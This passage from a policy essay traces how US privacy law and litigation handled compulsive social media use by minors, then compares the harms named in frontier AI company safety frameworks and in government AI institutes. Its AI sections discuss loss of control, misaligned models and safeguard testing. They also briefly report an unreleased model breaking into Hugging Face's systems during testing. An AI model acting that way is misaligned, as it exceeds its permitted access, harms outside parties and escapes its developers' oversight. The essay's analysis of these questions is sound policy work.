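The FTC's practice of enforcing privacy promises was poorly suited to addressing compulsive use of social media, or the depression and lost sleep that some researchers link to it. A 15-year-old may scroll through Instagram until three in the morning even if the company has never lied to her or collected data without her consent. The one federal law written specifically to protect children's privacy online also largely didn't cover compulsive use.

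### What the children's privacy law covers

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) grew partly out of FTC research. In June 1998 the agency told Congress that 89% of the children's websites it had surveyed collected personal information, while fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. The FTC recommended a law, and Congress passed one that October. The law addressed data practices because those were what the FTC had studied.

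COPPA applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services that actually know a user is under 13. These services must get a parent's consent, explain what data they collect, and let the parent inspect and delete it. They may not demand more information than an activity reasonably requires. The FTC can seek penalties for a first violation, and state attorneys general can also sue.

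An endless feed loads more posts as the user nears the bottom, so there is no natural place to stop. The company needs data to choose those posts, and COPPA covers that data only if the user is under 13. Once a parent has consented, the Act doesn't limit how long the feed runs or how often the app sends notifications to draw the child back. Most large platforms set their minimum age at 13, which let them act as if COPPA didn't apply to them, even though many younger children gave a false age.

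The FTC once tried to extend the law towards design. In January 2024 it proposed requiring companies to get a parent's consent before using certain data to prompt children to stay online. The proposal still treated the prompts as a problem of consent, and the agency left the requirement out of the final rule a year later.

### Internal documents and new plaintiffs

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook answered that the figure described girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that for 11 of the 12 problems studied, more of the girls struggling with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The research surveyed what teenagers believed and could not establish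 cause, but it did show that the company had investigated the problem and kept the results to itself.

Haugen also sent complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, alleging that Facebook had misled its shareholders. Accusing a company of making false statements was again the easiest way to bring a different kind of harm before a federal agency.

State attorneys general opened a joint investigation that November. It led 33 of them to sue Meta together in federal court in October 2023, while others filed in their own states' courts (McLaughlin, 2023, *California Leads Group of 33 Attorneys General in Lawsuit Against Meta*). They alleged that Meta had designed features to keep young people on its apps and had misled the public about the danger. They also made a COPPA claim over data from children under 13.

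Thousands of families had meanwhile begun suing Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap. From October 2022 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers handled the federal cases together in Oakland, California, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl handled a similar group of state cases in Los Angeles. School districts joined from January 2023, starting with Seattle's, and asked the companies to pay for the counsellors and other help their students needed. Kuhl dismissed the districts' claims in 2024 because their losses came from injuries to other people, but Gonzalez Rogers let similar claims largely proceed. Los Angeles Unified was among the districts still seeking money and changes to the apps in July 2026 (Sanganeria, 2026, *California school districts seek money, changes to social media apps in lawsuits*).

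### Blaming the design instead of the posts

Section 230 limits websites' liability for what users post. It blocked parents from suing a platform over posts about self-harm that they said had injured their children, because that claim would treat the platform as the publisher of the posts. Their lawyers therefore argued that the product itself was defective, regardless of what anyone posted on it.

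This argument had failed before. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after an ex-boyfriend used fake profiles to send many strangers to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was defectively designed because it could not keep an abusive user out. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 barred the claim because the injury came from what the ex-boyfriend had posted.

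Two years later, in May 2021, another appeals court accepted the argument in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video, and many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. Three young men died in Wisconsin after their car reached 123 miles per hour and left the road. The parents of two of them sued Snap over the filter. The court reasoned that Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product without changing or removing anything a user had posted, so the claim did not treat Snap as a publisher. The Facebook documents appeared four months after the decision.

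An endless feed is harder to separate from content than a speed filter, because people scroll to see other people's posts. In October 2023 Kuhl ruled that product liability law did not suit social media but that the families could sue for ordinary negligence. She reasoned that features such as endless scrolling could harm children regardless of which posts they saw. A month later Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. She let the families pursue claims over weak age checks, poor parental controls and filters that alter a person's appearance. But she held that Section 230 barred claims over the endless feed and the lack of default time limits or night-time blocks, because fixing those would change what the platforms published and when.

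She applied similar reasoning to the states' case in October 2024. She ruled that Section 230 barred part of their claim that the addictive features were unfair in themselves, but she allowed the claims that Meta had deceived the public and violated COPPA to proceed. The states had sued over compulsive use, but much of what survived resembled a case the FTC would bring.

### The verdicts of March 2026

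In the first Los Angeles trial, a young woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube liable, a day after a New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The $6 million award was small for either company, but thousands of similar claims were pending. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

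New Mexico's case covered child sexual exploitation as well as mental health. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the jury found thousands of violations, each counted separately towards a $375 million penalty. In early August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) and required warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

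Critics think the design argument evades Section 230 by relabelling editorial choices as design. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) describes the argument as a way of gutting the law without repealing it. The objection is fair for a feed, which exists to select and arrange posts. It is weaker for age checks or a filter that reshapes a teenager's face, since a company could change either without altering anyone's posts.

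### The settlement with the states

The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, starting with the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. According to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, the jury was only advisory, which left the final decision to Gonzalez Rogers. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal in the federal case the same day, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported. New Mexico already had its own judgment, Texas made a separate agreement, and Florida's attorney general declined to join because he thought the terms were too weak.

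Meta will pay the states at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other major platforms adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. The full $17.1 billion is about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The FTC's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was a similar share of a year's revenue, but Meta has a decade to pay the states.

The product changes go much further than the FTC's orders. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Several of them match claims that families made in 2023 and that Gonzalez Rogers held were barred by Section 230.

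| Alleged defect | Her 2023 ruling on the families' claim | Meta's 2026 commitment for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| No default time limit | Barred | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit |
| No block at night | Barred | Block from midnight to 6am unless a parent lifts it |
| Endless feed | Barred | Option of a feed that is not personalised |
| Weak age checks | Allowed | Stronger measures to detect minors and remove children under 13 |
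| Appearance filters | Allowed | Ban on filters that imitate cosmetic procedures |

Meta also agreed to hide like counts from minors, silence notifications during school hours, and accept an independent auditor who can report concerns to the attorneys general. If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to do so, although it would cost Meta another $5 billion. Its stated reason is that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. That is plausible, and it is a weakness of settling with a single company, since a regulator's rule would have covered every platform.

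Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers doubt a legislature or court could have imposed these terms, because the First Amendment protects speech. A federal appeals court ruling from September 2025 supports their doubt. It blocked part of a California law that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because that part probably violated the First Amendment. Meta has now accepted this restriction by contract. The states therefore obtained a remedy, but they have no precedent that would help them impose it on TikTok.

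### Whether social media causes the harm

Researchers still disagree about how much damage social media does. A 2023 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changed adolescents' health at the population level. Researchers at the University of Manchester later followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the next year. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths* (Xiao et al., 2025) followed more than 4,000 American children from about the age of ten. Total screen time at the start did not predict later suicidal behaviour, but children whose use was compulsive, or became so, had roughly two to three times the risk. Signs of compulsive use included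 feeling distressed without the app and trying but failing to stop. These findings may be compatible, since a harm concentrated among compulsive users could nearly vanish in an average over all users. However, neither the Manchester study nor the American one was an experiment, and children who are already unhappy may turn to their phones for relief.

The courts answered narrower questions than the researchers did. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the design of two apps had harmed one woman. The states could win their deception claims by proving that Meta had misled the public about risks it knew of, without measuring the effect on teenagers in general. A verdict is therefore weak evidence about the average effect on teenagers, and it can be right even if that effect is small.

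### Age limits and Congress

Legislatures have mostly responded by restricting who may use the platforms. Australia went furthest, and since 10 December 2025 has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies and none for children or parents. The platforms closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, though that figure does not account for teenagers who opened new ones. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to keep the most harmful material out of children's feeds, but its rules deal mainly with content and less with the time children spend viewing it.

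American states began passing age laws for social media in 2023, when Utah required parental consent for minors' accounts. Trade groups challenged many of these laws under the First Amendment, with mixed results. A federal judge struck down Arkansas's law in March 2025, but that November an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14 while litigation continued. California regulated the design of the platforms, barring companies from giving minors a personalised "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. An appeals court largely refused to block that restriction, though it did block a rule on likes.

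Congress acted fastest on a narrower harm. In October 2023 a student at a Texas high school used an app to make fake nude pictures of classmates and shared them online. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The FTC enforces the removal duty and can seek penalties even if a platform made no promises. Civil liberties groups warn that companies will delete lawful material to meet the deadline. Still, Congress went from a publicised case to a statute in 19 months, partly because hardly anyone disputed the injury or its cause.

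The Kids Online Safety Act has moved far more slowly. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February 2022, after hearings on the Facebook documents. Its central provision, a duty of care enforced by the FTC, would require platforms to take reasonable steps in designing their features to prevent harms such as compulsive use. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 to 117 without the duty of care, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Senate committee advanced a competing version on 5 August, according to *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee* (Campbell, 2026). The two chambers are divided over the duty of care, which would make compulsive design part of the FTC's mandate.

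### Why the remedy took so long

The orders of August 2026 were the first in the United States to make Meta change its apps because of this harm. They came almost five years after the first Facebook documents, and more than eight years after Facebook acknowledged, in December 2017, research suggesting that people who spend a lot of time passively reading posts may feel worse afterwards.

The FTC bears some of the responsibility, because its statute allowed it to do more. In December 2022 it charged Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, with unfairness for switching on voice and text chat by default, which exposed children and teenagers to bullying and harassment from strangers. Epic settled the claim, which concerned design and psychological harm and did not require the FTC to show that Epic had broken a promise. The FTC never sued a company over an endless feed on the same theory. Its framing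 also affected what people knew about such harms. The outside assessors who reviewed Facebook's privacy programme were not required to examine how the apps affected teenagers' sleep or mood. Facebook's own staff studied the question, but the public learned the results only because an employee copied them.

But families could sue without the FTC's permission, and Section 230 better explains why they started so late. Herrick lost in 2019 with an argument much like the one that succeeded in *Lemmon* in 2021, and the surge of cases came after that ruling and the documents. First Amendment challenges then delayed or defeated several of the state laws. Weak evidence also held plaintiffs back, since before 2021 they could cite little more than correlations.

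Australia has neither the FTC nor Section 230, yet its age limit took effect only eight months before the American settlement. This suggests that much of the delay came from the difficulty of proving the harm and the time governments needed to take it seriously, and less from the FTC's framing. The comparison is imperfect because Australian officials also relied on research and disclosures from the United States, which earlier FTC action might have produced sooner.

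The older framing influenced the form of the American cases. The attorneys general based their main claims on state consumer protection laws, many of them modelled on the FTC's statute. After the Section 230 rulings, they depended heavily on showing that Meta had concealed what it knew. They would have found it harder to sue a platform that had published its research and promised nothing, even if its feed had kept just as many children awake.

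## Frontier AI: the harms that company safety frameworks name

No US agency claimed frontier AI early, the way the FAA had claimed drones. The companies that build the models were the first to write down which dangers would make them hold a model back. They did so in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. Most frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Very few cover discrimination, and the leading developers set no threshold for the kind of harm to young users that brought social media companies to court.

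### How severe risk became the subject

The framing took shape in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted that AI had prompted calls for oversight on many issues and said they would "focus on one such issue", that new models could pose severe risks to public safety through misuse or accident. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose such risks. Their examples of these capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

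They gave three reasons why these models might need rules of their own. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not notice them before release. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent its misuse. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards.

Each of these reasons also applies to harms short of catastrophe. For example, a developer can fail to notice before release that a chatbot encourages some users to harm themselves. The restriction to severe risk was a choice of subject, and the paper presented it that way. It said that "risks posed by current AI systems should be urgently addressed" and that rules for frontier models should be one part of a broader set of policies. The excluded harms were therefore already known when this framing began.

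The definition included the harm itself. "Aircraft" and "motor vehicle" describe only objects, and the rest of the statute determined which harms regulators addressed. A body set up to oversee frontier models in this sense would therefore have the task of addressing catastrophe from the start.

Several of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. In Gusfield's terms, the developers' staff helped define the problem that their employers would come to own. But they thought self-regulation, though an important first step, would probably not be enough, and they discussed giving a public authority the power to punish violations or license models.

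The companies began publishing safety frameworks before any such authority existed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework that September, OpenAI published one in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

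### How a framework works

A framework starts with a threat scenario, a plausible way a model could lead to catastrophe. The company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability that would make the scenario realistic, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. For the most dangerous capabilities, some frameworks also require safeguards during development.

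In one scenario, a person with little training uses a model to make up for the expertise they lack to produce a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI has a similar threshold, but compares the model's help with what the person could have done using the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is useful because a company that compared each model only with the one before could find every increase small while the total became large.

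Testing is difficult because companies can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Instead, they compare a model's answers with those of experts, and some run uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps novices. They also test versions without the usual safeguards, because an attacker may get around them. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that such versions of its research tool were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. When a result is this close, the company has to make a judgement. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

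Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. The company can exempt trusted users, such as legitimate researchers, from some of this screening. It pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any screening. A higher threshold applies to models that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

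The main advantage of this method is that it can start before anyone is injured. Waiting for something to go wrong, as NHTSA mostly does with driverless cars, would be an unacceptable way to learn that a model can help cause a pandemic. But the method only addresses dangers that a company has already thought of.

### Which harms the frameworks cover

The table compares three leading developers with two companies whose lists are unusual. The entries for Anthropic come from its July 2026 policy, those for OpenAI from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and those for Google DeepMind from the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The entries for NVIDIA and Cohere come from METR's December 2025 comparison. "Yes" means the company lists the harm among the risks its framework addresses.

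| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | NVIDIA | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Malware |
| Loss of control | Yes | Research only | Yes | No | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
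| Privacy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harm to users, such as encouraging self-harm | No | No | No | No | No |

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Automated AI research is on the list because a model that does the work of a company's researchers could speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives sooner.

The table shows only which harms can trigger a framework's special tests and safeguards, so a company may address a harm marked "no" in other ways. METR counted cyber operations among the risks in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The current policy has no threshold for them, but Anthropic also has a usage policy that governs what customers may do.

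The other companies' lists were similar in METR's comparison. Meta covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft and Amazon added forms of automated AI research, and xAI covered malicious use and loss of control. Of the twelve frameworks, eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, two covered manipulation and two covered discrimination. None listed privacy as a separate category.

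NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also releases models, listed unlawful discrimination at scale beside weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, departed further from the usual list, naming malware, child sexual exploitation, illegally discriminatory outputs and insecure computer code. METR attributes the difference to an emphasis on risks in particular fields of use. Cohere's customers may also have influenced its list, since a bank that uses a model to assess loans can be sued for discrimination but is unlikely to worry about pandemics. A safety framework can include ordinary harms, so the short lists at other companies are not technically necessary.

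### How manipulation moved on and off the lists

Manipulation has moved on and off lists of frontier AI harms more often than any other harm. Anderljung and colleagues included personalised disinformation among their first examples, and OpenAI's 2023 framework listed persuasion as a tracked category, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would handle the problem through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

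OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI would now track a capability only if its danger was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

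These tests favour some kinds of harm over others. Discrimination in hiring is not novel, and it may harm people one rejected application at a time. A loss of trust in news might be enormous, but it would be gradual and hard to measure. Requiring a danger to be measurable also resembles Gusfield's loop, because a company has less reason to develop a way of measuring a harm it doesn't track.

Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists praised the revision for its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. OpenAI had earlier said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The new framework allowed it to release a model with High capabilities once its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

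Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change others' beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Because the threshold covers only large-scale misuse, it would probably not apply to a chatbot that makes a lonely user dependent on it without anyone intending it.

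Google DeepMind (2026) has since described how it studies manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign them to receive information without AI, talk to a model that has no explicit instruction to manipulate them, or talk to a model that does. The researchers then measure what the participants believe and do. This separates how often a model tries to manipulate people from how well it succeeds. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory, but the experiment shows that a company can make a harm easier to measure once it decides to track it.

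OpenAI also took up harmful manipulation again in May 2026, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The document also covers loss of control, weapons, and cyberattacks. OpenAI kept its older framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The law thus widened the list of harms that OpenAI had to address in public without changing the company's own list of tracked categories.

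### How twelve frameworks scored

A company can name a harm in its framework without promising to do much about it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern their own decisions. The assessors scored each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, supporting each score with quotations and reasons.

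Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices would have scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

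Most companies also scored near zero for committing to look for risks they had not already identified. They concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks, and few described how they would add new ones. This weakness is more serious than the absence of any particular harm, because someone with evidence of a neglected injury would have no defined way to make the company consider it, much as people worried about filming had no suitable procedure at the FAA.

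Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and reflect whether a commitment exists more than its quality. They also acknowledge that comparing a young industry with nuclear power was bound to produce low scores. Cohere's result shows why the table of harms should not be read as a ranking. Cohere covered discrimination, which the leading developers left out, but still came last, partly because the assessment gives higher scores to detailed plans for catastrophic risk.

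### Objections to the lists

The complaint that focusing on catastrophe distracts people from present harms is older than the frameworks. In March 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored worker exploitation, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power.

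The objection is largely correct about what the frameworks contain. The companies reply that they handle other harms elsewhere. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. It wants to keep the framework focused on the risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". In 2024, Google DeepMind similarly described its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* as a complement to Google's existing practices.

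Company safety frameworks have good reasons to list only a few harms. A capability threshold suits a danger that appears once a model becomes skilled enough, but even a weak model can discriminate or leak personal data. It would also be disproportionate to stop developing a model because it sometimes reveals an address. A longer list might have staff spending their time on paperwork for minor risks.

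But the other policies do not always carry the same obligations. Anthropic's framework requires it to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering the threats the framework lists. It requires no equivalent report on harms such as privacy violations or users' distress, which leaves the company free to decide how much to publish about them.

Other critics think the frameworks underrate loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against it were "vastly underdeveloped" and often amounted to open research questions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the 2025 version, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model could therefore become very good at AI research without triggering them.

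An incident in 2026 strengthened this criticism. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework based on capability thresholds depends on the company estimating its models' capabilities correctly.

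OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, said the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The incident quickly changed how OpenAI treated a harm that was already close to those on its list. As with NHTSA and blocked ambulances, that gives little reason to expect an equally quick response to discrimination or privacy harms.

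The two groups of critics make different demands, but a company could write stronger measures against loss of control and also publish regular evidence about harm to users. These demands compete mainly when they require the same staff or testing time.

### In what sense a company policy is a first regulator

A company has no jurisdiction over anyone else, and it writes its own mandate. It can revise that mandate without the notice and public comment that the FAA needed for its drone rule. It also doesn't have to answer people who think its framework omits something important, whereas the FAA had to explain publicly why it left privacy out.

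In other respects, a framework works like a regulator. It defines which dangers count, requires staff to collect evidence about them and can keep a product off the market. On paper, a developer has more control over its next model than NHTSA has over a new robotaxi. This power has had some effect. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might reach the framework's highest cyber threshold, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It later concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold, according to *Path to Astra*.

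A company that writes its own safety framework also decides whether its commitments last. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument is reasonable, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

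Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the main harm it addressed changed much less than the company's promises about it. The 2026 threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds is worded nearly the same as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), except that it no longer mentions radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added other dangers, including automated research and misaligned AI, but these also concern catastrophe. Anthropic can easily rewrite its framework, so legal obstacles cannot explain this continuity. Pierson's set-up costs may be part of the reason, since the company has already built its biological tests and classifiers. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic still thinks these are the worst dangers.

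Outsiders have had few ways to hold companies to their frameworks. The FTC could in principle treat a broken safety promise as deceptive, but that gives companies a reason to promise little, as its privacy cases did. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. It can be hard even to confirm that a company still has staff responsible for its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind its framework in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

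A framework therefore acts as a first regulator mainly by shaping how the harm is understood, and only weakly through its authority. Its influence is still considerable because, as GovAI notes, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have based binding rules on the frameworks.

Developers now ask for more than company policy. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all frontier developers. In November 2026, its chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and illustrated AI's risks with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The same month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards to keep people in charge of increasingly capable AI. A public regulator that started from these proposals would probably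 adopt much of the companies' list of harms.

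## Frontier AI: which harms laws and government institutes adopted

Governments began regulating AI before any company published a safety framework. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which combined product safety law with the protection of fundamental rights. That December New York City enacted a law on bias in software that screens job applicants. Both were meant primarily to protect people whom an algorithm might wrongly reject, rather than to prevent catastrophe. The later laws on frontier AI hardly mention wrongful rejection.

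### Who regulated AI first

In the EU, the Commission has the strongest claim to being the first regulator of AI. Its proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and required makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams, to manage their risks and check their data for bias. A model with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme well. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, EU legislators added rules for such models to a proposal that already framed harm by intended use. The final Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

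In a March 2023 white paper, the British government left AI to existing regulators and listed fairness among the five principles they should apply. The data protection regulator had already published guidance on AI. No existing regulator had claimed frontier models, so the government set up a taskforce for them that year and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November.

No American agency claimed AI as a whole. New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor test hiring software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and to publish a summary. In April 2023, four federal agencies, including the FTC, announced that existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection applied to automated systems. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed that October, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and also ordered work on discrimination,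 privacy and workers' rights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies were arguably the first to regulate frontier models specifically, since Anthropic published its framework a month before Biden's order and kept it after the order was revoked.

Catastrophe was thus a late framing of AI in general, but it was applied early to frontier AI, which governments had come to treat separately. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers this division reasonable. Rules for frontier models add to sector rules against bias and exploitation, and each regulator can concentrate on what it does best.

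This defence depends on the sector rules working. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the months after New York City began enforcing its law on hiring software in July 2023, and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used software the law covers, but outsiders could not tell, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies. In the EU, the AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, but legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027. People rejected by biased hiring software will therefore get their protections over two years after the duties for general-purpose models took effect, although the Commission proposed those protections first.

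### The British and American institutes

When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, the government said the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humanity losing control of AI. Its founding document included plans to evaluate effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities, and stated that the institute was not a regulator. The institute had no legal power to require companies to provide models, so its testing depended on their cooperation.

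In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The FAA had been equally open about excluding privacy, but it could cite its statute as the reason. British ministers had written both versions of the institute's mission, so they could have kept the earlier one.

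The change was probably smaller in practice than on paper. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and its staff could evidently still study some social harms that the new mission did not emphasise. In December 2025 the institute reported a survey in which about a third of British participants had used AI for emotional support or social interaction during the previous year.

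The American institute also began with a broad mission. The Biden administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The White House said the institute would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance on issues including algorithmic discrimination and privacy. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. The new mission did not mention discrimination or privacy.

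Both institutes dropped discrimination from their stated missions within 19 months of their founding. In each country, a new government took office between the founding and the change. This fits poorly with the idea that a first framing persists, because the missions started broad and became narrower. Pierson's set-up costs may explain part of the pattern, since both institutes kept the subjects for which they had built tests. But politics explains the American change more directly, because the new administration regarded much of the work on bias and misinformation as censorship.

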